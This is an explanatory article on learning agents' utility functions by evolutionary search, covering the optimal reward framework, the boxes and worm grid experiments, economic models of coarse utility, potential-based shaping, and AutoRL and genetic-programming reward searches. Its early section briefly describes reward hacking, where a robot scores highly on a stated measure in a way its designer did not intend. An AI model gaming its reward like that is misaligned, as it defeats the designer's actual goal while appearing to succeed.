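# Learning Agents' Utility Functions by Evolutionary Search

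## What it means to evolve an agent's utility function

Evolving an agent's utility function means using trial and selection over many generations to find the function by which the agent scores outcomes. A researcher sets up a population of learning agents that score outcomes differently. Each agent learns from its own utility function, an outside test compares the results, and altered copies of the best performers form the next population. The method is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback.

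Evolving an agent's utility function is modelled on biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts artificial intelligence, where an engineer usually supplies the feedback, with animals, whose motivation comes from evolution across generations. Injuries, for example, lower an animal's chance of reproducing, and the animal learns to avoid them because they hurt. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call this inner evaluation a "motivation system" and argue that it has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

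People evolve utility functions because good feedback is hard to write down. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the dilemma in robotics. A reward given only for finishing the task matches what the designer wants, but it arrives so rarely that the robot may learn nothing from it. Extra points for progress speed up learning but also make reward hacking more likely, where the robot scores highly on the stated measure in a way the designer did not want. Some tasks are hard to describe at all. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving, which people can judge when they see it, even though much of what they know about it is tacit.

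### Agent, policy, reward and fitness

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses. Learning changes the policy. In reinforcement learning a reward function produces a number r at each time step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, write that total as

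J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over chance events and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A utility function is any function by which an agent scores outcomes, whether the agent learns or plans. In reinforcement learning, it takes the form of a reward function. *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* (2021) cleanly separates utility from policy. Each simulated animal has a "happiness network", which changes only through evolution, and a policy network, which learns at every time step. The reward is the change in the animal's happiness since the previous time step. Two animals could therefore start with the same policy and the same learning method but come to behave differently because they inherited different happiness networks.

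Many utilities are weighted sums of parts, called component utilities. For instance, *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplements the task reward with separate terms for agency (the agent's action visibly changed something), novelty and reactivity, and uses evolutionary search to set the weights.

Fitness, the selection criterion, is separate from the reward and is the external test that determines which utilities survive into the next generation. In animals it corresponds to reproductive success, and *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) gives the user's goals that role in robots. In an experiment from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), for example, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which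 it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. The reward functions in the search assign a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, so a reward function can penalise thirst even though fitness never counts it.

The learner receives reward at every step and uses it to change its policy, whereas the search receives fitness only after a whole lifetime and uses it to change the reward function. *R^2E* (2026), a reward-search framework for settings such as physics simulations, uses the task metric only for selection and never shows it to the learner. A designer can also translate the fitness criterion directly into reward, for example by giving one point per meal when fitness is the number of meals. Singh, Lewis and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and it is the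 obvious baseline that any evolved utility has to beat.

### Why search by evolution

An evolutionary search works on a population of many candidates at once. Selection scores the candidates and keeps the better ones. Mutation makes a small random change to a copy of a survivor, and crossover combines parts of two survivors in one child. A mutation might change the weight on food from 0.8 to 0.9 if the utility is made of weights, or rewrite one term if it is program code.

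Most modern machine learning improves a score by computing its gradient, which is how much the score would change if each parameter moved slightly. This requires a smooth mathematical path from the parameters to the score. But a utility's weights affect an agent's fitness through a lifetime of learning, which may end in a human verdict or a death. As Hazra and colleagues note, a human verdict can't be differentiated. Evolutionary search requires only knowing which candidates did better, and Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, give the same reason for using it to discover objectives.

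Evolutionary search has a smaller advantage when the criterion is an ordinary task score. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) cites several methods that adjust a reward function by gradient ascent on the agent's task return, without a population. So the argument from gradients is strongest when a person or an ecosystem selects the agents.

### The two loops

The procedure has an inner loop, in which an agent learns during its lifetime under a fixed utility, and an outer loop, which changes the utilities between generations. In its plainest form:

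```
choose a selection criterion and a form for the utility
create a population of utilities at random
repeat for each generation:                      # outer loop
    for each utility in the population:
        repeat for several lifetimes:
            place a new, untrained agent in an environment
            at each step of its life:            # inner loop
                act and observe the result
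                compute the reward from the utility
                adjust the policy to earn more reward
            score the whole lifetime by the selection criterion
        fitness of the utility = average of those scores
    keep the utilities with the highest fitness
    refill the population with mutated or recombined copies
return the utility with the highest fitness
```

Agents inherit their utility function but not their policy, which each new agent has to learn from scratch, though some systems let survivors keep what they have learned. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) traces this arrangement to a 1991 algorithm by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which each agent inherited a network for evaluating its situation and kept it unchanged for life.

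It also takes a lot of computation, because each fitness value requires at least one complete training run. Metoyer's search was small, adjusting only twelve numbers with 10 candidates in each of 12 generations. It used CMA-ES, a method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes it toward the ones that score best. But each candidate had to learn two tasks from three random starting points, so the search took 720 training runs of about two million steps each.

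Averaging over several lifetimes also matters, because a mediocre utility function can score well by chance. Metoyer's best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 when new agents learned from the same reward with fresh random seeds.

### One generation by hand

The following example uses invented numbers. Agents live for at most 100 days and spend each day in one of three places. The burrow gives no food and does no damage. The meadow gives 2 units of food and does 1 point of damage a day, and the thicket gives 5 units of food and does 10 points of damage a day. An agent dies on the day its total damage reaches 200. The selection criterion is the total food eaten in a lifetime.

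Each agent has a utility with two weights:

daily reward = (food weight × food eaten) − (harm weight × damage suffered)

An agent learns by trying each place for two days, then settles wherever the daily reward was highest. Over those six days, every agent gets 14 units of food and takes 22 points of damage.

| Agent | Food weight | Harm weight | Reward in meadow | Reward in thicket | Settles in | Fitness |
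|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | thicket | 104 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | meadow | 202 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −7.0 | burrow | 14 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | meadow | 202 |

Agent A eats well in the thicket for 18 days and then dies. Agent C weights harm so heavily that even the meadow's reward is negative, so it stays in the burrow, where the reward is zero, and stops eating. Agents B and D spend their remaining 94 days in the meadow.

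The search keeps B and D and replaces A and C with two children, E and F. E is a copy of B with random changes of +0.10 to the food weight and −0.15 to the harm weight, which gives it weights of (0.90, 0.25). F takes its food weight from B and its harm weight from D, and small mutations bring its weights to (0.75, 0.60). In the new generation, F settles in the meadow and scores 202. E's mutations make the thicket attractive again, so it scores 104 and will probably be discarded in the next round. Average fitness still rises from 130.5 to 177.5.

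The selection criterion doesn't include harm, yet the agents that do well have a substantial harm weight. An agent with the fitness-based reward (food weight 1, harm weight 0) would choose the thicket and score 104, because this learner compares days and doesn't account for damage shortening its life. A more far-sighted learner would rely less on the harm weight. B and D tie despite quite different weights, because any food weight between half and three times the harm weight leads to the meadow. Selection acts on behaviour, so in this small world it doesn't favour any of those utilities over the others.

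### Who judges, and what the designer still supplies

People often describe evolved utilities as goals that nobody specified in advance. How far that is true depends on what does the selecting.

Choosing a measurable score specifies the goal but leaves open the reward that will teach an agent to reach it. In Metoyer's study, agents solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors, and fitness is their success rate over the course of training. The search sets the strength and timing of four drives, which are tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. Metoyer chose the puzzles, the four events, the mathematical form of the drives, and the learning algorithm.

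Hazra and colleagues object to this arrangement because anyone who can design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward just as easily. They call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The objection seems right for a task like driving, but it is less convincing when success is easy to check and hard to learn from. On one of Metoyer's training puzzles, where success was clearly defined, agents that learned from the task reward, with or without a bonus for novelty, averaged a success rate of at most 0.6 per cent over the first million steps.

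Human comparisons remove the need for a fitness formula. In REvolve, evaluators watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better driver or declare a tie. The Elo system, also used for chess ratings, turns these votes into fitness scores, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. The researchers still provide a task description, a simulator, the list of variables that a reward may use (such as speed), and the evaluators themselves. The evaluators can judge only what a video shows. In a small test with two raters, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that human judgements of task completion correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks but at only 0.36 on tasks of assisting patients. Success in the patient tasks can depend on things that are invisible on video, such as contact force.

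Survival and reproduction can select agents without a score or a vote. In such open-ended worlds, Abrantes and colleagues write, the fitness function "is not defined anywhere"; agents whose behaviour keeps them alive leave more offspring. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, prefers this because a permanent objective set by the modeller may stop suiting the agents when their world changes. Bailey's simulated creatures inherit the weights of their reward components from their mothers, as modified by the mothers' own experience. But Bailey still chose the world's physics and food, the energy cost of every action, the list of possible actions, and the components and starting values of the reward, all of which affect which creatures survive. A designer who gives up the score therefore still has a good deal of influence over the result but can't direct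 it, since nothing makes the surviving utilities useful for any particular task.

Diversity makes sense as a criterion when nobody knows which tasks will come up later. Habitats, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves a population of reward functions and trains a policy on each. A reward function survives if its policy scores higher on it than every other policy in the population, and higher than random behaviour. A language model then picks parents and proposes changes, partly based on how differently the policies behave. The search uses no task score. Bolouri and colleagues still supply the interface to each environment, the training procedure, the language models' prompts and the definition of diversity, and the search also draws on the language models' existing knowledge.

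### Neighbouring methods

Evolving policies directly leaves out the inner loop. In one simulation in *Evolving Self-supervised Neural Networks* (2019), evolution sets the connection weights of the agents' networks, the food an agent eats determines whether it breeds, and no agent learns during its life. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain examples of behaviour, so it needs those examples first, and Bailey points out that several different rewards may explain the same ones. Learning from human preferences usually trains a separate model to predict people's judgements and uses the predictions as the reward, whereas Hazra and colleagues use people's votes only to decide which reward programs survive.

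## When a searched-for utility beats the obvious one

If the selection criterion is a known score, the simplest utility is the fitness-based reward. Searching for a different utility takes many training runs, so the result has to be enough of an improvement to justify them. A searched-for utility beats the criterion when it makes up for something the agent can't do. In the example of the burrow, meadow and thicket, a moderate harm weight nearly doubled the food that an agent ate, because the learner couldn't foresee that damage would shorten its life.

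### The optimal reward framework

In 2009 Singh and colleagues treated the choice of a reward function as an optimisation problem in its own right. A designer specifies an agent, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function. The optimal reward function is the one that gives this agent the highest fitness on average. With M for the environment and E, as before, for an average over chance events, the equation is:

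```
r*  =  arg max      E           E           F(h)
        r ∈ R     M ~ P    h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩
```

The term "arg max" picks out the r that makes everything to its right as large as possible.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the burrow, meadow and thicket example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, including its learning method and settings | A learner that tries each place for two days, then settles |
| R | The set of reward functions open to the search | All pairs of food and harm weights |
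| r | One reward function from R | Agent B's weights, 0.8 and 0.4 |
| P | The probability of each environment | Certainty, as there is only one world |
| M | One environment drawn from P | That world |
| ⟨A(r), M⟩ | The agent living in M and learning from r | Agent B living in that world |
| h | The history of everything the agent observes and does in a lifetime | B's 100 days |
| F(h) | The fitness of that history | 202 units of food |
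| r* | The optimal reward function | Any weights that lead to the meadow |

The equation averages twice, once over the environments the agent might be in and once over the many ways its life could go in each environment.

In this framework, fitness can be any score of the agent's whole lifetime, and the agent can learn or plan by any method that uses a reward. R has to include the fitness-based reward. The optimal reward depends on the agent, so a reward that is optimal for one learning method or lifespan may not be optimal for another.

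### Why the optimum can't lose but a search can

The optimal reward function never does worse than the fitness-based one. Write V(r) for the average fitness that the agent reaches with reward r, and r_F for the fitness-based reward. Since r_F is itself a member of R, and the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member,

V(r*) = max V(r) ≥ V(r_F)

This follows from the definition alone. It doesn't tell a designer how large the gain will be, and the gain may be zero.

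A real search has no such guarantee. It tests only some members of R, and it may miss both r_F and any better reward function. It also estimates V(r) from a limited number of lifetimes, so the top-scoring candidate may have won partly by luck, as Metoyer's did. Including r_F among the candidates solves the first problem but not the second. A fair test runs the winner and r_F on new lifetimes and tunes the learner's settings separately for each. Singh and colleagues did tune separately in their grid experiments, scoring each reward function by its best result over a coarse range of learning and exploration rates.

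The guarantee also no longer applies when the environments change. Suppose damage in the thicket now heals overnight, so nobody dies early. Agent B's harm weight, which was useful only because damage used to kill, still makes the thicket unattractive, so B settles in the meadow and eats 202 units. An agent with the fitness-based reward settles in the thicket and eats 14 units during its trial days and 5 a day for the remaining 94, or 484 in total.

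### Two boxes on a grid

The best-known demonstration of the framework is an experiment with two boxes. An agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. The boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six possible layouts, and the layout stays the same for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and by then the food has escaped. The agent therefore has to eat on the step right after it opens a closed box. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, and the agent is hungry the rest of the time.

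The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total of future reward if the agent takes action a in state s. After every step the agent updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor (0.99). The maximum runs over all actions b available in s′. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from rewarding states to the actions that lead to them. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

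Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions, each of which gives a number between −1 and 1 to every possible combination of hunger and box status. None of them refers to the agent's location, so no reward could tell the agent where its boxes were. The comparison averaged over 200 sampled environments and had two conditions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. These were the best reward functions:

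| Agent | Boxes | Constant: best overall | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best overall | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
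| Hungry | One closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it. In the constant condition, the best reward function therefore gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before the agent has eaten anything. In the step condition, it gives a smaller penalty, −0.01 instead of −0.05, which is incentive enough because the agent learns from differences between states.

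During the 10,000 steps without food, agents with this reward ran between the empty boxes and opened them, which Singh and colleagues describe as play. When food appeared, these agents already knew how to reach the boxes and open them, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. The reward function encoded that opening boxes is useful, which was true in every layout, and each agent learned where its own boxes were.

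Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running got them more food because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make this true. The experiment therefore shows that a searched-for reward can win, but it isn't evidence of how often one would win in a world that wasn't designed for it to win.

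Too much play lowered fitness. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents neglected to eat. A similar balance appeared in the food-and-water world, where thirst keeps an agent from eating. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions there, with each agent living for 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well, and the best was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. A designer could easily guess that thirst deserves a penalty, but a search is useful for finding its size, which is much harder to guess.

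Part of the improvement came from giving hunger a small negative reward, which is simpler than rewarding play. A reward of zero for hunger did much worse, although adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The Q-table starts near zero, so if every hungry step gets a small negative reward, the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores. Unless a designer tunes this constant before comparing an evolved utility with a fitness-based reward, the evolved utility will get credit for a gain that the constant alone could have provided.

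Singh and colleagues found these rewards by near-exhaustive search, with no population, mutation or inheritance. Testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments takes 10.8 million lifetimes for each setting of the learner. This was feasible because each reward consisted of only seven numbers, and the researchers chose which values to try after experimenting with the boxes. The results are therefore evidence about what good rewards look like, but don't show whether evolution would find them. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) points out that exhaustive search doesn't scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead used gradients to adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime. The definition of an optimal reward is the same whether the search uses a grid, gradients or genetic programming, which breeds rewards as small programs.

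### What the gain depends on

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced a much larger gain. The agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. It can't see the worm until it reaches the same square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. At each step the agent works out the best plan according to a model it has learned from experience. But the model treats the current observation as the complete state of the world, so it can't represent where the agent has already looked.

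The candidate rewards had two components. The first is 1 when the agent eats. The second, a recency term, is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before, and the next worm was always somewhere else. An agent that moved at random did better, eating 60.5 worms. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency, and its agent ate 408.7 worms.

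Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain such gains by the agent's limits, such as a short planning horizon or a poor memory. An agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward. If it maximises expected fitness, it already picks the best of all possible strategies, where a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history. Changing its reward can only make it pick a different strategy, and none has a higher expected fitness.

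This argument assumes an agent that knows how likely each environment is and can remember and compute everything. Sorg and colleagues offer the general claim as a conjecture. Singh and colleagues cite a matching result from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who found that an agent that fully understands how its world works does strictly better by valuing only its number of descendants than by also valuing eating or sex. Lifespan also matters, because a Q-learner with a simple fitness-based reward would find the best policy given enough time in an unchanging world, but agents in the boxes experiment generally died before finding it.

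To test the explanation directly, Sorg and colleagues let the agent in the corridors see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From some squares, it had to plan eight steps ahead to reach food. When it couldn't plan ahead at all, it acted at random whatever its reward, and when it could plan eight or more steps ahead, a reward only for eating was optimal. At depths in between, a searched-for reward with the recency term did better than the eating-only reward. At some of these depths, it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

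Three further tests gave the agent unlimited foresight but a faulty picture of the world. In the first, the worm was hidden again. In the second, the agent couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. In the third, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, but its model assumed that its movements had nothing to do with where the worm was. The numbers are worms eaten per step:

| World | Random agent | Reward for eating only | Best searched-for reward | Comparison agent |
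|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

For the hidden worm, the comparison agent tracks where it has already looked. For the other two worlds, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the confusing squares. When rewarded only for eating, the agent in the dark-room world kept entering the room and leaving by the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The reward found by search penalised the agent for being where its model made errors, so it took the long way round.

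These figures suggest comparing the gains from a better reward with those from a better agent before starting a search. In the dark-room and fan worlds, the better reward closed nearly the whole gap. In the hidden-worm world, an agent with the better reward achieved only about 65 per cent as much as one with a suitable memory, so adding the memory would have been the better fix if feasible. Sorg and colleagues also expect a separate reward to help less as agents become less limited.

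Sorg and colleagues also tested the rewards in a changed environment by swapping those for the dark room and the fan world. The fan world's reward scored 0.0896 in the dark room, and the dark room's reward scored 0.0782 in the fan world, both far above the fitness-based reward's 0.0335. Even a version with its weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 worked well in both worlds. The rewards transferred because they depended on errors in the agent's own model, a weakness that both worlds exposed. B's harm weight failed in the healed thicket because it depended on a fact about the world that had changed. But Sorg and colleagues designed both worlds, and they call the result preliminary.

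They also tried Acrobot, a task they hadn't designed, in which a two-link robot arm hangs from a fixed joint and has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The usual reward is −1 for every step. The search could include the tip's height in the reward, and the best reward was roughly the height minus 0.1 at each step. This reward helped at every resolution of the learner's estimates except the coarsest, and changing the reward often helped more than refining the resolution further. The idea of rewarding height came from people, and Weaver and Tao had used such a reward in 2001, but the search found the balance between height and time.

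### Utility for an agent that sees coarsely

Economists have similarly asked why animals have a taste for food instead of desiring only offspring, if offspring are what counts in evolution. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, answer that one animal has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses the odds. An animal tries each option once and commits to the one that yielded more, choosing at random after a tie. A yields more with probability 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. An animal born with a taste for A chooses it every time. Its inherited utility reflects the experience of many ancestors, much as a searched-for reward reflects the results of many simulated lifetimes.

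Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, studies an agent with another limit: it can tell levels of utility apart only coarsely. He compares the agent to a voltmeter, which is informative only when its range suits the voltages it measures. If the range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if the range is too low, the needle hits the stop.

In the simplest case, the agent has a single threshold, c. It chooses between two meals whose sizes are independent draws from the same distribution, and it wants the larger one. Any meal above c feels good and any meal below c feels poor. If one feels good and the other poor, the agent picks correctly. If both feel the same, it picks at random and is wrong half the time. Let p be the probability that a meal is smaller than c. Both meals fall below c with probability p² and both fall above it with probability (1 − p)², so

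probability of a mistake = ½p² + ½(1 − p)² = ¼ + (p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, so mistakes are rarest when p = ½. The threshold should therefore be the median meal size, which makes the agent wrong a quarter of the time. If half of all meals weigh less than 11 grams, for example, the threshold should be 11 grams, even though meals of 2 and 9 grams will then feel the same to the agent.

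The best arrangement of N thresholds spaces them equally in probability, so nine thresholds divide the meals into ten equally common groups. The chance of a mistake falls to 1/(2(N + 1)), or 5 per cent for nine thresholds. Utility is the number of thresholds a meal exceeds. Because the thresholds are close together where meals are common, utility rises steeply there and is nearly flat elsewhere.

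Choosing the worse of two similar meals loses little fitness, but Robson's criterion counts all mistakes equally. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, used expected fitness as the criterion instead. He found that utility should be steep where choices are frequent and mistakes lose a lot of fitness. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, compare the two results. When there are many thresholds, Robson's criterion makes their density proportional to f, the density of outcomes, while Netzer's makes it proportional to f to the power 2/3. If one size of meal is eight times as common as another, it gets eight times as many thresholds under Robson's criterion but only four times as many under Netzer's. Netzer's criterion gives rare outcomes more thresholds because the few mistakes made there tend to be large.

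The agent in these models always values more food at least as highly as less, so its utility keeps fitness's ranking and changes only the scale. The grid experiments also reward things that fitness ignores, such as opening an empty box. In both cases, the gain disappears when the agent's limit is removed. As the number of thresholds grows, mistakes approach zero, and an agent that can distinguish every level will choose the same meals under any utility that rises with meal size.

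The economic models also suggest a remedy for changing conditions. Suppose meals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that under Robson's criterion a meal of 0.5 has a utility of 0.5. If large meals become common, so that the probability of a meal smaller than x is x⁵, the best utility for the same meal falls to about 0.03. Robson and colleagues show that thresholds can follow such a change if the two on either side of each outcome move slightly closer together. With larger moves, the thresholds adapt faster but settle less precisely. Because this utility adjusts within a lifetime, it can follow changes too fast for selection across generations. Robson and colleagues derive the best utility and assume that natural selection has already found it, so their results, like the grid experiments, don't show evolution finding it.

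### Shaping, which leaves the best policy alone

A designer who only wants faster learning may not need to change what the agent is aiming for. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus called potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its normal reward. In a life without a fixed end that starts in state s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

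[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts. The bonuses therefore can't change which policy is best, and an agent can't raise its total by circling towards the goal and away again. But the bonuses give it useful feedback long before it reaches the goal.

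The same property limits what shaping can do. Singh and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that a shaping bonus is equivalent to starting the Q-table with different values, which learning gradually overwrites. In the step condition of the boxes experiment, a shaping bonus for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food. For the hidden worm, shaping wouldn't help because the agent's best plan under the fitness-based reward gets it stuck, and shaping preserves that plan.

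Planners with short foresight are an exception. If an agent adds up rewards only d steps ahead, the cancellation leaves a final term, γᵈΦ(s_d), which depends on where the plan ends. Shaping can then keep steering the agent towards promising states throughout its life. Search and shaping can also be combined. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find shaping rewards.

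Shaping is the safer first choice when the agent could eventually learn the task from the criterion alone. If more training won't remove the obstacle, as when the agent lacks memory, the designer has to either improve the agent or search for a reward that changes what it pursues. The new reward could lead the agent to pursue something the designer doesn't want.

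## Choosing what the utility function is made of

A search can find only the utilities in the set R that the designer lets it consider. After choosing the selection criterion, the designer therefore has to decide what a candidate utility consists of. Singh and colleagues used a table with one number for each combination of a few conditions, such as hungry and thirsty. Later work mostly uses one of four other forms, which would look like this in the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket:

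| Form | Example of a utility | Example of a mutation | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on components | 0.8 × food − 0.4 × damage | Change 0.8 to 0.9 | The components and how they combine |
| Program | food − damage × damage | Replace "damage × damage" with "damage ÷ 2" | The variables and operations |
| Neural network | A network that takes in food and damage and puts out a reward | Add a small random number to every connection weight | The inputs and the network's layout |
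| Reward signal | 1 in the meadow, 0 elsewhere | Change the thicket's 0 to 1 | The places or moments it distinguishes, and the allowed values |

### Weights on hand-picked components

When a candidate is a list of weights, the search can drop a component by setting its weight to zero, but it can't add one that the designer left out. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) kept the terms of existing rewards and searched only for new weights. They did this for four simulated tasks, which were making an "ant", a two-legged walker or a humanoid travel, and making a humanoid stand up. People had already tuned the standard rewards for these tasks by hand. Each reward adds up three or four terms: achievement (speed or height), a penalty for effort, a bonus for staying alive and, except for the walker, a penalty for impacts.

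Their system, AutoRL, trains up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, each with its own reward weights. It picks the first weights at random, then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which weights to try next. Despite the paper's title, AutoRL uses no mutation or crossover, but it still selects the best reward by an outside test. In one set of experiments the test was distance travelled or height reached, and in another it was the total standard reward.

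AutoRL beat the hand-tuned baseline on all four tasks with both learning algorithms Faust and colleagues tried, SAC and PPO. But AutoRL could pick the best of up to 1,000 agents, so a fairer comparison is with a search that kept the standard reward and tuned the learner's settings, such as its learning rate. AutoRL beat that search on all four tasks with SAC but on only two with PPO, the walker and the travelling humanoid. The headline gain of 489 per cent is over that search, for the travelling humanoid with SAC. Faust and colleagues also report a gain of 64 per cent on the humanoid, apparently with PPO. The gains were fairly small on simpler tasks.

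AutoRL returns the best policy that any of its agents learned, so its result can come from one lucky training run. That suits someone who needs a single good walking policy, but it doesn't show that new agents would do as well with the same weights.

The winning weights differed greatly between learners. When the criterion was the humanoid's distance, the search with SAC ended with weights of 0.91 on speed, 0.99 on effort and 0.34 on impacts. With PPO, the corresponding weights were 0.19, 0.49 and 0.84. This fits the principle that the optimal reward depends on the agent, although very different weights can also produce the same behaviour, as agents B and D showed.

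Choosing a criterion for the standing task also took some knowledge. Faust and colleagues used the humanoid's height, which gives credit for partial progress. The obvious test, whether the humanoid stands about 1.4 metres tall, would have given an agent that had learned to sit up the same score as one that had learned nothing, and few agents ever passed it. No agent fully stood with height as the criterion, though the best ones rose to a steady crouch. When the criterion was the standard reward, AutoRL with SAC produced a humanoid that stood up but kept falling and standing up again.

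### Programs

A program can combine variables in ways that nobody listed in advance. Genetic programming usually stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, and crossover moves a branch from one parent into the other. In some newer systems, such as REvolve, a language model rewrites the program instead.

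Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved rewards with PushGP, a system that can in principle search all computable functions. The test was the food-and-water world, where thirst keeps the agent from eating and returns with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. Singh and colleagues call it the Hungry-Thirsty domain, and their brute-force search had picked this reward table:

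| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Niekum first gave the programs the same two variables as the brute-force search, hunger and thirst, and the evolved reward outperformed the brute-force one. Each variable is either true or false, so such a program can produce only four different rewards, just like the table. The improvement therefore came from setting those rewards more precisely, since the brute-force search could try only preset values, while evolution could use any value between them.

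Next, Niekum added the agent's x and y position. This larger search lagged behind the two-variable search until around the tenth generation but ended with a slightly better reward. Position may help because food and water are always in corners, though the corners change from one lifetime to the next.

Niekum also added two and then four "distractor" variables, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, so evolution can apparently pick out the relevant variables. This saves the designer some work, but the designer still has to include those variables among the candidates. Four distractors is also a mild test, given that hundreds of readings describe a simulated humanoid.

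In a longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that searching for a reward may be especially useful when environments vary, when they change over time and when agents live briefly. In notes on the study for a bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon describes the gain in an unchanging world as statistically significant but slight, and the gains with changing worlds and short lives as larger. According to Langdon, the programs handled only decimal numbers, which made them much like ordinary formulas, and their output was added to the usual reward. The search space was therefore much smaller than "all computable functions" suggests.

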